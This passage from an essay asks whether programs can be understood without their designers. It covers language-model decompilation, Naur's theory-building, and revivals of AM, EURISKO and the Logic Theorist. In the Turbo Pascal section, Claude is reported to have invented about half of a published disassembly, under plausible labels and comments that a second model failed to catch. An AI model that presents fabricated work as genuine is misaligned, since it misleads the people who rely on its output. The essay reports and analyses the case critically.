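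With ordinary software, anyone can compile a million programs whose source is public and get a million examples of compiled code paired with its source. Researchers have used such pairs to train language models to recover source code from compiled code. Because trained networks have no source code, researchers have no comparable collection of large networks paired with correct explanations.

### Language models that recover source code

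Traditional decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays use fixed rules to convert machine code into an intermediate form, work out how control passes between parts, guess the types and print something close to C. Kohli and colleagues consider them very good at preserving what the code does, but the decompilers' output has invented names, fragmented types and awkward jumps. Language models treat decompilation as translation. Their code is much easier to read but sometimes does something slightly different from the original.

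The usual measure of success is the re-executability rate, the share of decompiled functions that compile again and pass a set of tests. *SK2Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of about 70% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and about 60% on MBPP, a similar set. It also reports that existing models failed on roughly half of the HumanEval tasks. *CoDe-R* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports a rate above 50% with a model of only 1.3 billion parameters, which it describes as a first for that size.

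Tan and colleagues divided the work between two models. One recovers the structure of the program, with placeholders such as var3 and field2 in place of names. During training it earns a reward only if its output compiles, and a further reward for getting the placeholders right. The other model then guesses the names, and its reward depends on how close its guesses come to the originals in meaning. If u is the decompiler's output, i is the version with placeholders and s is the finished source code, the method relies on the approximation

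P(s | u) ≈ Σ P(s | i) · P(i | u)

where the sum runs over the possible versions with placeholders. The exact formula would have P(s | i, u) in place of P(s | i). Tan and colleagues drop the u because they think that the decompiler's messy output adds almost nothing to the naming task once the structure is clear. In other words, the naming model doesn't find the names in the program. It has learned what programmers usually call things in code with that structure.

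This can go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the original function, tableRemoveWhite, went through a table and removed some of its entries. An earlier model, LLM4Decompile, correctly turned the decompiler's jumps into a readable loop, but it misidentified the table as a different structure called _glist and named its parts to match. A reader who trusted those names would misunderstand what the data was.

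Kohli and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, using 45,000 test samples from nine types of processor and five levels of compiler optimisation. Agent4Decompile, which repeatedly compiles, runs and corrects its own drafts, was the best at producing code that compiled and behaved like the original. Performance fell when the compiler had optimised the code aggressively. Stripping the symbol table mainly made the results less readable, as we would expect if names help people understand code but don't affect how it runs.

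They also give reasons to be careful with the published percentages. More than 20 papers had used 53 different measures. A function may compile by itself even though the model has misunderstood its inputs, so the rest of the program can't call it properly. Nearly all the earlier work was on C and C++, and when Kohli and colleagues tried Go, Rust, Fortran and Ada, both language models and traditional decompilers did far worse. They tested only two off-the-shelf models on these languages, so others may do better. HumanEval consists of small, self-contained exercises that have been public since 2021, so a model may have seen many of them before. Recovering one also doesn't show that a model could recover a commercial program.

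### A disassembly that was partly invented

In *Turbo Pascal 3.02A, deconstructed* (March 2026), the software developer Simon Willison described asking Claude to take apart Turbo Pascal, a compiler and text editor that Borland sold in the 1980s. The whole program took up 39,731 bytes. Willison asked Claude to divide the file into labelled segments, decompile the machine code, and rewrite it as readable code with extensive notes.

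Claude produced an attractive interactive page that mapped 17 segments, including a floating-point engine, a file manager and a code generator. Willison asked another model, GPT-5.4, to check the working files for obvious hallucinations, and it found none. The stakes were low, so he published the page.

A Hacker News user called rep_lodsb, who knew assembly language, then looked at the code. A routine labelled EmitByte saved and restored a register for no reason, which no competent programmer would have done in a program this small. The instructions turned out not to be in the Turbo Pascal program. One of them would have to appear in the file as the bytes B0 E8, and a search for those bytes showed that the published snippet was not there. Another routine contained an instruction that could not have worked.

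Willison showed this criticism to Claude, which reviewed its work and agreed. Claude estimated that it had invented roughly half of the program, with plausible labels and comments throughout, while other parts were accurate. Willison doesn't report that anyone checked this estimate independently.

EmitByte is a good example of McDermott's wishful mnemonics, because a compiler very likely contains a routine that emits a byte, and the name made the code under it look right. Willison's request did not include a test like the one Agent4Decompile uses. Reassembling the published instructions and comparing the result with the original file byte by byte would have exposed the invented code, although it could not have shown whether the labels and comments on the genuine code were correct.

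## Knowledge that stays with the designer

The parking function in the last section returns a charge of −3 pounds for a member who stays zero hours. This may be a mistake, or the programmer may have known that the ticket machine never reports a stay of less than an hour. A reader can't tell which from the source code, even with all its original names and comments, because the answer depends on the ticket machine and on what the programmer knew about it.

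Peter Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that programmers mainly produce this kind of knowledge, a "theory" of how the program handles some activity in the world. He considered the program text and its documentation secondary.

Naur took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone has a theory, in this sense, if they can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. It doesn't have to be abstract, and planning where to put the furniture can involve one. According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond anything in its documents:

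- explain which aspect of the world each part of the program corresponds to;
- say why each part is the way it is;
- respond to a request for a change with a modification that fits the existing design.

Naur argued that to change a program well, a programmer has to notice that a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought people recognise such similarities the way they recognise faces, tunes or the taste of a wine, without criteria that anyone could write down. Similarly, to have Newton's theory of mechanics, a student has to know that force equals mass times acceleration and also see that the law applies to both a pendulum and a planet.

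This seems right about how people recognise things, but documents may still help a reader develop the same ability. Students learn to recognise pendulum problems partly from worked examples in textbooks.

### The compiler that two groups worked on

Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler. Group A had written a good compiler for a language he calls L. Group B needed one for a slightly larger language, L + M, on a different computer, and decided to start from A's work. Under a contract between the groups, A gave B the annotated program text, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

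B then proposed ways to add M and sent them to A for review. In several major cases, B's proposals did not use facilities that the compiler already had and instead added patches that would have destroyed its power and simplicity. Members of A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. B finished its compiler with this help, and other programmers in B's organisation later took it over without A's advice. About ten years later, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible but that many miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

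Naur mentions that the documentation discussed the neglected facilities at length, so B had the information in writing and didn't see that it was relevant. That is good evidence that documents often fail to pass on a theory, but weaker evidence that nobody could have written the theory down. There was also no third group that got the same documents and an extra year to study them, and deadlines might have caused the later decay as much as missing knowledge did.

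In his other case, programmers installed and repaired a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. They had worked on it full time for several years, beginning during its design. They relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they already knew, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and full guidance from the producer, yet regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

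### Dead programs

Naur says that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, though it can go on running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone wants a change that nobody can make intelligently. To revive the program, a new team has to rebuild the theory, which Naur calls "strictly impossible" to do from documentation alone.

Naur then softens the claim. He writes that reviving a program is at best costly and that the new team may end up with a theory that differs from the original and conflicts with parts of the program text. He would rather the new team discard the text and solve the problem afresh, which he expects to cost no more. These passages are easiest to reconcile if he means that a new team can never be sure of recovering the *same* theory. That leaves open whether it can recover a good enough one, which people have recently tried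 to do with several famous AI programs from the 1950s to the 1980s.

### What Lenat's thesis left out about AM

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM for his doctoral thesis at Stanford in the mid-1970s. It started with concepts from set theory and a large collection of heuristics, which are rules of thumb, for finding examples, noticing patterns and defining new concepts. It arrived at numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

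Ritchie and Hanna's *AM* (1984) uses the program of the same name to illustrate a problem with AI research. They thought too much of it consisted of building impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas behind them, and they found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". According to the introduction, which appears in Partridge's 1990 reprint of the paper, a researcher's written theory may not match the program in detail, and some authors play down or even conceal the mismatch. The theory then gets credit for the performance of a program that may work quite differently.

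Lenat had drafted a reply by October 1982, so he must have seen the criticism well before it appeared in print. He strongly agreed with its moral but wished that the critics had picked somebody else's program, and he admitted that looking at his seven-year-old code again made him shudder. He conceded several points:

- The thesis listed 243 rules, but the code contained about 150, some of them very big. He had often coded three related rules as one lump and separated them when he wrote the appendix.
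- The program did not store one class of rules where it should have, given the scheme in the thesis.
- The rules that suggested new tasks, when the program was running out of promising ones, had moved around in the code from month to month.

Lenat insisted that the control structure, which chose the next task and gathered the rules for it, worked as he had reported, but he conceded that he hadn't described the rules in enough detail. This concession is important because the rules produced most of AM's interesting behavior. He wrote that a fundamental source of AM's power was writing and testing tiny Lisp programs. A reader could therefore understand how AM chose its tasks without learning why those tasks led to worthwhile results.

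Lenat also said in his defense that his critics had correctly guessed the answer to every question in one group, which suggested to him that the thesis hadn't been too sloppy. If he was right, two outsiders had recovered part of his theory from documents. But they also misunderstood what he meant by "blending" rules together, and they needed Lenat to tell them which of their guesses were correct.

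### Why AM worked, and why it stopped

The designer didn't have the whole theory at first either. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown published a fuller reply in 1984, *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. They traced AM's success to a close fit between Lisp and mathematics, which meant that a small change to a short Lisp definition often produced another meaningful concept. One of Lenat's definitions tested whether two lists were equal. In words, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if both of these hold:

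1. their first elements are equal;
2. the rest of one list equals the rest of the other.

If AM deletes the first condition, the definition no longer compares elements. It only removes one element from each list at a time and checks that both run out together, so this crude edit has produced a test of whether the lists have the same length, and with it the idea of size. Lenat had already written, in a 1983 paper on EURISKO, that AM had this helpful property by luck.

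Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, explained how AM got from there to numbers. A heuristic called CANONIZE took a strict test and a looser one and looked for a function f that connected them:

same-size(x, y) if and only if equal(f(x), f(y))

The function AM found replaced every element of a list with the symbol T. The lists (a, b, c) and (7, 8, 9) both became (T, T, T), so lists of the same size became equal. Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers", and AM then defined addition and multiplication on them. In Haase's view, Lenat himself supplied the connection between the lists and the idea of number when he chose that name. This is a milder case of the wishful mnemonics that McDermott had warned about.

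AM never used CANONIZE again. Haase studied AM and its successor EURISKO in detail and reimplemented parts of both. He based his first prototype almost directly on Lenat's descriptions. He found that CANONIZE could recognise only a few fixed kinds of difference between lists, such as added or reordered elements. Its first success produced lists of Ts, which had no structure left for it to work on, so it was of no further use. Haase built his own program, Cyrano, to avoid this problem. It grouped lists into proper classes, such as all lists with five elements, and could then group those classes again.

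The computer scientist Tom Dietterich nevertheless considered AM a methodological failure because, he said, nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. That seems too harsh, given what Lenat, Brown and Haase worked out. Haase even thought Lenat's own efforts to explain AM's problems were unusual in AI, where researchers tended to drop a project after a handful of examples.

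### EURISKO runs again, but nobody has explained it

EURISKO could modify its own heuristics as well as its concepts. Lenat used it in several fields, but it became famous for *Traveller*, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Fleets he designed with EURISKO won the national tournament two years in a row, despite rule changes in between. One trick was to include a small, unarmoured and extremely agile ship. The enemy's big ships couldn't hit it, so they could never completely defeat the fleet.

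Lenat helped EURISKO find these designs. He let it run overnight, and each morning he removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the win and the program with 40%. The fleets therefore depended partly on Lenat's judgement, which no listing of the code could contain.

The source code was not public for about 40 years. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public* that Lenat guarded the source, avoided technical details in his papers and later said that he had kept no copy. This added to doubts about what EURISKO had achieved. Sceptics pointed out that only Lenat had seen the program, that nobody had reproduced its results, and that his descriptions of the winning fleet varied.

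In November 2023, after Lenat's death, White_Flame reread a passage in Lenat's thesis that invited readers to steal AM and named its files. A search for those names led to an online archive of old Stanford files, where Lenat's had been password-protected during his lifetime. The archive contained code for both AM and EURISKO. A programmer who goes by seveno4 then got EURISKO running "with almost no changes" on Medley, a surviving version of Lenat's Lisp system. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 gives a few lines of instructions for starting the program, including a setting from 0 to 100 for how much it prints.

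The AM files are less convenient to use. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame warns that one file is much newer than the rest, so the program may need an older version of that file. Lenat had also split another file into two at some point.

No one seems to have used the running program to explain the tournament wins. On a *Traveller* players' forum, the discussion *Eurisko lives* celebrates the recovery but still says the program "somehow" generated the best fleets. A commenter on *Let's reimplement EURISKO* was baffled to find almost no follow-up work. A serious but little-known analysis might exist, but the recovery hasn't produced a generally accepted explanation.

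The surviving files may also be the wrong ones. Someone who later worked for Lenat recalled that at Xerox he had used the same saved memory image (a snapshot of everything in the computer's memory) for three years. The image was full of forgotten leftovers that affected the code in unpredictable ways, and it has almost certainly disappeared. If the winning version of EURISKO depended on these leftovers, even Lenat couldn't have reconstructed it from his source files.

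EURISKO runs, but it is still dead by Naur's definition because no team yet has its theory. White_Flame found the code dense and often uncommented, and doubted that people would do more than get it running, which was all they had done with SHRDLU, an earlier program that followed typed English instructions.

### ELIZA and the Logic Theorist

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the conversation program ELIZA in the 1960s and published its method and best-known script in 1966. The program looks for keywords in the user's sentence, splits the sentence around them and fits the pieces into a reply. Because the method was public, people wrote working imitations for decades before researchers found printouts of the source code in Weizenbaum's archives at MIT. The printouts filled in details, and *Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026) recounts how Shrager's team restored the program on an emulated computer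 of the period.

The Logic Theorist needed much more reconstruction. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created it in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. Some people consider it the first AI program. Shrager worked from a well-documented version that Einar Stefferud published in 1963 to teach IPL-V, a programming language that is no longer used. He wrote a new interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for the language, mostly from its manual.

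Once the program had stopped crashing, the difficult part was telling bugs from normal behavior. The Logic Theorist is supposed to explore dead ends and back out of them, so when it failed to prove something, Shrager couldn't tell whether it had a bug or was searching normally. Shaw had described the same difficulty in an interview in the 1970s, so the program's designers evidently faced it too, even though they had the theory of the program.

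Shrager then had two language models, Gemini and Claude, read thousands of lines of the program's execution record. Claude traced one fault to a routine that copied lists, but the routine appeared to match the manual. Shrager finally fixed the fault by changing one line, with the help of an original version of the routine from a 1962 deck of punched cards. David Moews, who wrote a second interpreter, also found that copying an empty list had to produce a new empty cell, which the manual doesn't seem to mention. Moews and Shrager (2026) conclude in *Executable Archaeology* that some of a program's meaning may survive only in old artifacts.

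### A proof that looked right

Shrager reported that the Logic Theorist now ran "completely correctly" and proved 16 of 23 theorems. This turned out to be too optimistic, because Stefferud's version contains a faulty rule. The original program could chain two implications together: if p implies q, and q implies r, then p implies r. Stefferud's code allows the first link to be something other than an implication. Where C is any logical connective, it reasons as follows:

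from (q C r) and (r implies s), conclude (q C s)

This is valid if C means "or", but not if C means "if and only if". Suppose q and r are false and s is true. Then "q if and only if r" and "r implies s" are both true, but "q if and only if s" is false.

One of Shrager's worked examples depends on the faulty case. The theorem is "P if and only if (P or P)", and he says the program proves an implication in each direction. The printed steps prove only that P implies (P or P), which the program then chains onto "P if and only if P". The same steps would also yield "P if and only if (P or Q)", which is wrong whenever P is false and Q is true. Shrager knew the program better than almost anyone, but he still read a sensible argument into a faulty one because the conclusion happened to be true.

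The designers' own writings could have raised the alarm. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon had explained why their program could not prove a theorem numbered 2.13, and Stefferud's version produces a proof of it. (This proof uses the "or" case of the faulty rule, so it is valid, but the original program had no such rule.)

Moews also got the earliest version, from 1956, to run. Only people had executed it before, when Simon recruited his wife, his children and some students to play its parts. The published code had typos, missing definitions and a routine that could run forever when replacing a variable with an expression that contained the same variable. Replacing p with (p or q), for example, leaves another p to replace. The human performers had presumably used common sense at such points. The program could also detect that it had found a proof but could not print it.

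After repairs, Moews's version proved 40 of the first 52 theorems in the relevant chapter of *Principia*. The designers had reported 38 for their 1957 version. Stefferud's version proved 33, not counting two questionable proofs, including that of theorem 2.13. The similar scores suggest that Moews recovered the method, but they don't show that he recovered the exact design, because he had to invent operations that Newell and Simon had described only informally and rewrite parts of one proof method.

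### Reconstructing a change that nobody recorded

Sometimes a program listing preserves enough information to work out what its author did. In *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming*, Shrager, Pitman and Golec (2026) describe reviving Simon's Heuristic Compiler, a 1961 program that wrote short programs. The revived program reproduced most of Simon's published examples but failed on a routine called SET SIGNAL MINUS.

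The listing described this routine in two ways, by its function and by the states of memory before and after it ran. The program always tried the functional description first. It needed a similar routine to imitate, found none, and stopped without trying the other description. When the researchers deleted the functional description, the program produced exactly the code in Simon's paper. The card numbers in a 1963 listing suggest that the functional description was added later, so Simon's published result probably came from an earlier version of the program. The people who wrote the program didn't have to explain this, although the researchers had a published answer to check against.

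### Programs that an AI model wrote

In the same project, Claude Code did most of the programming. The team also revived KBEmacs, a programming assistant from 1984 that had run on special-purpose Lisp computers. Claude assembled and debugged software to replace the missing features of those machines. KBEmacs then ran 14 commands from an old test and generated programs that matched the 1984 output. The two revivals took about 1,500 calls to the model and six hours of machine time.

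The match is good evidence that the new layer works for those commands, but not that any person could explain the layer or adapt it for the rest of the test. Kent Pitman, who had been on the original KBEmacs team, advised on the project, so it had somebody who knew the old machines. Many people who ask a model for a program have no such colleague and may never read the code, so by Naur's definition their program would be dead from the start.

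A language model can answer questions about code it has written and modify it on request, two of the abilities Ryle associated with having a theory. Naur, writing in 1985, assumed that only people could have one. Even without that assumption, the model's answers may be unreliable, as Willison's half-invented disassembly of Turbo Pascal showed. A new session also usually starts without the reasoning from the previous one unless somebody has saved it. Shrager preferred to keep one long session with Claude rather than switch between models because it had built up so much context.

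In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior developers completed short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A randomly selected group could use an AI assistant. On a quiz testing their understanding straight afterwards, this group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand, and the gap was largest on questions about debugging. The group with the assistant finished slightly sooner, but the difference in time was not statistically significant. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score higher than those who just had it write the code.

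In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested how easily programmers could extend code that someone else had written with an AI assistant. Their experiment involved 151 people, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others were then randomly assigned some of the resulting code to extend without AI. The speed and quality of their work did not differ significantly between the two kinds of code.

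These results are compatible. The first suggests that people who rely on an assistant learn less about what they have just used. In the second, the newcomers hadn't written the code in either case, so they all had to learn it by reading it. Using an assistant may therefore do little harm to a program whose author is about to leave, and more harm where a team expects the people who wrote it to stay and maintain it. Both studies used small tasks with a person in charge throughout, and they provide little evidence about large programs that AI agents write with hardly any supervision.

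### Can documents, tests and study replace the designer?

Good documentation only partly answers Naur, because designers have to guess in advance what a stranger will ask. Much of what they know consists of facts they could easily record. A single comment, "the machine never reports less than one hour", would explain the oddity in the parking function. But Shrager thought the IPL-V manual exceptionally well written, and it still didn't settle how the list-copying routine should work, probably because its writers thought the answer too obvious or too minor to include.

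Tests also help because they let a newcomer find out whether a change has broken anything. The KBEmacs team left a printed test with the expected results, and it was still useful more than 40 years later. But a test that records what a program does doesn't necessarily show that anyone wanted the program to do it. If someone creates a test for the parking function by running it and saving the answers, the −3 becomes an expected result. Three of the six sequences in the KBEmacs test failed on the original machine in 1984, so a perfect revival might have to fail them too.

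The strongest reply to Naur comes from the work of outsiders who studied programs at length. Haase explained why one of AM's heuristics could work only once, and Moews found and repaired faults in two old programs without help from the people who wrote them. Both could do at least some of what Naur expected of someone who has the theory. If "strictly impossible" means that outsiders can't reach a working understanding, these cases are strong evidence against Naur's claim.

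These were favourable cases, though, because the Logic Theorist came with several published descriptions and logic provides an independent standard of correctness, so Moews could show that Stefferud's rule was wrong without knowing what Stefferud had been thinking. Someone studying EURISKO can test whether a fleet wins its battles, but has no similar way to find out why Lenat kept one heuristic and deleted another.

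Inferring a designer's intentions from code also involves guesswork. The 1956 listing of the Logic Theorist uses an operation called PM that Newell and Simon never defined. They did define an operation called PA, but the listing never uses it. Moews decided that PM and PA were the same operation, which is very likely correct, but the people who could have confirmed it are dead.

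## Complexity that nobody intended

Even a designer who is present and wants to help sometimes can't explain a system, because its parts affect one another in too many ways for anyone to track.

The number of possible interactions usually matters more here than the number of parts. A system of 1,000 parts has 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs of parts. If any part can affect any other, someone who wants to understand the system may have to consider every pair. Suppose instead that the same parts form 50 modules of 20, and that modules affect each other only through interfaces, the agreed points where one module passes something to another. Each module contains 190 pairs of parts, or 9,500 across all 50. Adding the 1,225 pairs of modules gives 10,725, about 2% of the original number.

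The difference grows with size. Doubling the number of parts to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of pairs in the first system, to 1,999,000, but only slightly more than doubles it in the modular system, to 23,950. Checking every pair would also miss effects that require three parts acting together, and 1,000 parts contain about 166 million groups of three. In a real system most parts never affect each other, but someone studying it doesn't know in advance which ones do.

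### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon's classic paper *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a complex system as a large number of parts that interact "in a nonsimple way", so that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still can't easily infer what the whole will do. Many such systems are nearly decomposable, Simon's term for systems in which the interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible.

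His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If Tᵢ is the temperature of cubicle i, then (for cubicles of equal size)

rate of change of Tᵢ = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where rᵢⱼ measures how easily heat flows between cubicles i and j. It is large if they share a room, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they don't touch. The table shows a small made-up case with two rooms of two cubicles each, in a row, where r is 1 per hour through a partition and 0.01 per hour through the wall.

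| Time | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0°, 20.0° | 30.0°, 40.0° |
| 3 hours | 15.2°, 15.3° | 34.7°, 34.8° |
| 2 weeks | 24.6°, 24.6° | 25.4°, 25.4° |

For the first few hours, the rooms barely affect each other. After that, each room affects the other only through its overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough. Simon reports a proof that any system with this pattern of strong and weak links behaves the same way. An investigator can therefore study each room on its own, and then study the building without tracking individual cubicles.

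A search is far shorter when parts can be tested separately. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who can only try the handle faces 10²⁰ combinations and will have to try half of them on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 10 × 50 = 500 tries.

The building is an easy case, however, because heat flow is linear, so a small leak has a small effect. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that non-linearity is a problem for near-decomposability and that the 1962 paper didn't discuss it. Computer programs are full of non-linearity. A single bit sent from one module to another may determine whether the second deletes a customer's records, so a reader can't dismiss a connection just because very little data passes through it.

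### SHRDLU's select crew of experts

Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which followed typed English instructions about toy blocks, caused this kind of trouble in its own laboratory. *Understanding LISP Programs* (Rich and Shrobe, 1974), a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that even after several rounds of tidying meant to clarify how its parts interacted, some of the program "should be touched only by a select crew of experts". The worst parts were where the routines that handled meaning interacted with the dictionary.

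Rich and Shrobe blamed the relationships between modules, which multiply much faster than the code grows. One of their examples is a routine that requires a particular type of list. Lisp could check that the routine had received a list, but not that it was the right type, so whoever wrote the calling module had to know about the requirement.

A large program needs several programmers, but then none of them understands the whole program. Giving the job to one person doesn't help much, because one person usually can't keep track of all the interactions either.

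In their working paper, Rich and Shrobe describe SHRDLU's reputation as "well known" but give no record of failed changes. They were proposing a tool to help programmers with this problem, so they had a reason to emphasise it. But they worked in the laboratory where Winograd had written the program, so they were in a good position to know. They also noticed that more powerful programming languages encouraged people to write more complicated programs, including SHRDLU. Better ways of organising code may therefore lead to bigger programs that are just as hard to follow.

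### How patches erode modules in climate models

Climate scientists face the same difficulty in much larger programs. A general circulation model simulates the atmosphere and oceans on a grid. Approximate sub-models, called parameterizations, represent clouds and other processes too small for the grid.

The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010) that "analytic understanding" of such models is extremely difficult or even impossible. By this they meant being able to tell how far each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures. O’Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their three main reasons before disputing the conclusion:

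- Modularity is "fuzzy", because the sub-models keep interacting while the program runs instead of each finishing its work and handing over a result. Developers also build and test each new sub-model alongside the ones already there.
- Developers use kludges, which are inelegant fixes that improve the whole model's performance at the time but may not be right in general.
- Later parts come to depend on earlier ones, kludges included, which makes the earlier parts hard to remove. Lenhard and Winsberg call this generative entrenchment.

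Suppose a climate model's clouds reflect too much sunlight, making it 2 degrees too cold. A scientist who hasn't found the cause adjusts the soil sub-model until the temperature is right. If a colleague later corrects the clouds, the model becomes 2 degrees too warm, so the correction looks like a mistake. The clouds and the soil may still be in separate files with clean interfaces, but nobody can judge one without the other any more. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2022) argues that parameterization, kludging and tuning (adjusting values until the results fit observations) are to some extent unavoidable in complex simulations, and that they all erode modularity in this way.

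As evidence, Lenhard and Winsberg cited projects that compare climate models from different institutions. Thirty-one groups took part in the first big one, which began in 1989, and ran their models with the same sea temperatures and sea ice. Some scientists had hoped to trace each model's strengths and weaknesses to particular sub-models, but according to Lenhard and Winsberg, they largely had to postpone this.

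O'Loughlin replies that the comparison itself may have been the obstacle. The 31 models differed in many ways at once, and each team knew only its own model well. Researchers working on a single model can change one thing at a time. When scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research gave their model new emissions data and its surface temperatures came out too high, they ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations. They concluded that the main cause was the model's cloud-producing part, which depends on particles in the air.

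Researchers could sometimes diagnose errors across several models too. In 1995 Gleckler and colleagues studied 15 climate models, some of which implied that ocean heat was flowing the wrong way across much of the southern hemisphere. They suspected errors in the simulated clouds. When they corrected the models' cloud effects using observations and recalculated, the implied heat flow was in the right direction.

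These cases show that people can sometimes trace an error to a component. It is less clear whether they also show the "extent" to which each component is responsible, a part of the definition that O'Loughlin thinks is obscure. Suppose a model multiplies the outputs of two sub-models, and each output is 2 when it should be 1. The result is 4 instead of 1, an error of 3. Whichever sub-model the scientists repair first, that repair removes 2 of the error, and repairing the other removes the remaining 1. Experiments can find both faults, but there is no single correct way to divide the error between them.

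Interactions between components can make an error slow to diagnose. With 20 suspect components, each of which can be switched between an old and a new version, trying every combination takes 2²⁰ runs, or slightly more than a million. Switching each component alone and then every pair takes only 210 runs, which is feasible. This will probably be enough if a few components cause most of the trouble, but not if the error depends on eight components together.

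The dispute matters in practice because some recent models overestimate equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) asks whether scientists can still repair such models piece by piece if Lenhard and Winsberg are right.

### A circuit that evolved on a chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, presented a working electronic circuit. Unlike with a climate model, nobody had decided what each part of it should do.

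Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made up of small cells, with a memory whose bits determine what each cell computes and which of its neighbours it takes input from. He used a corner of 10 × 10 cells, controlled by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock, but the circuit didn't have one. Its cells respond within a few nanoseconds, while a single cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds, and many people thought the task was impossible.

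The process started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer then repeated these steps:

1. Load each string onto the real chip, play it ten half-second tones in random order, and score it by how much its average output differs between the two frequencies.
2. Keep the best string unchanged.
3. Make 49 new strings by combining and slightly altering the old ones, using high scorers more often.

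None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run ended at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced the wiring and found that only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. Next, he disabled cells by fixing their outputs at 0 or 1, and left each one disabled if the circuit worked as well as before. He could not disable the remaining 32 cells without making the circuit work worse.

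Some of the 32 cells had no path to the output. One didn't send its own result anywhere, yet the circuit worked very badly when Thompson held that result constant. Two working connections also ran through this cell, but he had left them unchanged. He suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The wiring diagram was complete and correct, but it didn't show the analog behavior that the circuit used. The chip's makers intended its cells as logic gates, which use only 0 and 1, but the gates are made of transistors, whose voltages also pass through every value in between. The algorithm kept any arrangement that scored well, whether or not it used those in-between voltages. The resulting circuit depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. Warming the chip with a light bulb or cooling it by opening the laboratory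 windows shifted the frequencies that the circuit could tell apart. In another corner of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

Later tests explained part of this. The disconnected cells lay beside or on the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and interfering with them seemed to change the delays. But the researchers also found that the circuit stopped all detectable activity within about 20 nanoseconds of each rise in the input. When the input fell again, the circuit took less than 200 nanoseconds to respond correctly to how long the input had been high. The researchers couldn't find out where it stored that information. They ruled out hidden pulses and heat from the circuit itself, and neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the effect. Their best guess was a slow build-up or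 loss of electric charge somewhere in the chip.

Thompson could have answered any question about how he ran the experiment without clearing this up, so the opacity comes from complexity rather than concealment. Size also has little to do with it, since 32 cells form only 496 pairs. But anyone who traces the wires will miss some of the interactions between cells.

Ordinary software rarely has this problem because chip designers work hard to make transistors behave like logic gates, so that a program gives the same results on any suitable chip. A trained network does too, apart from small rounding differences. Its weights may be hard to understand, but they specify the whole computation.

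### Large systems that people understand together

In the discussion of Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, one commenter suggested that any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful. The commenter who cited the Unity game engine replied with two other counterexamples: RenderMan, Pixar's software for simulating light and producing images, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. People can divide the work of understanding such systems, as they do with a laptop. The engineer who designs the laptop's battery doesn't need to know how the operating system stores files.

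Thompson explains why things that people design tend to be modular. To design Thompson's circuit on paper, an engineer would have to consider the equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it at every stage. Since nobody can do that, engineers divide a system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at a higher level. The resulting modularity helps later readers because they have much the same limits as the designer.

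Simon gives a different reason for modularity, which doesn't require the builder to understand anything. He imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts. When the phone rings, whatever they are assembling falls apart. Tempus puts each watch together in one go. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins these in tens, and joins the results in tens again, so that a watch takes 111 small assemblies. If p is the chance of an interruption with each part and q = 1 − p, the average number of parts that someone has to add before completing an assembly of n parts is

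(1 − qⁿ) / (p · qⁿ)

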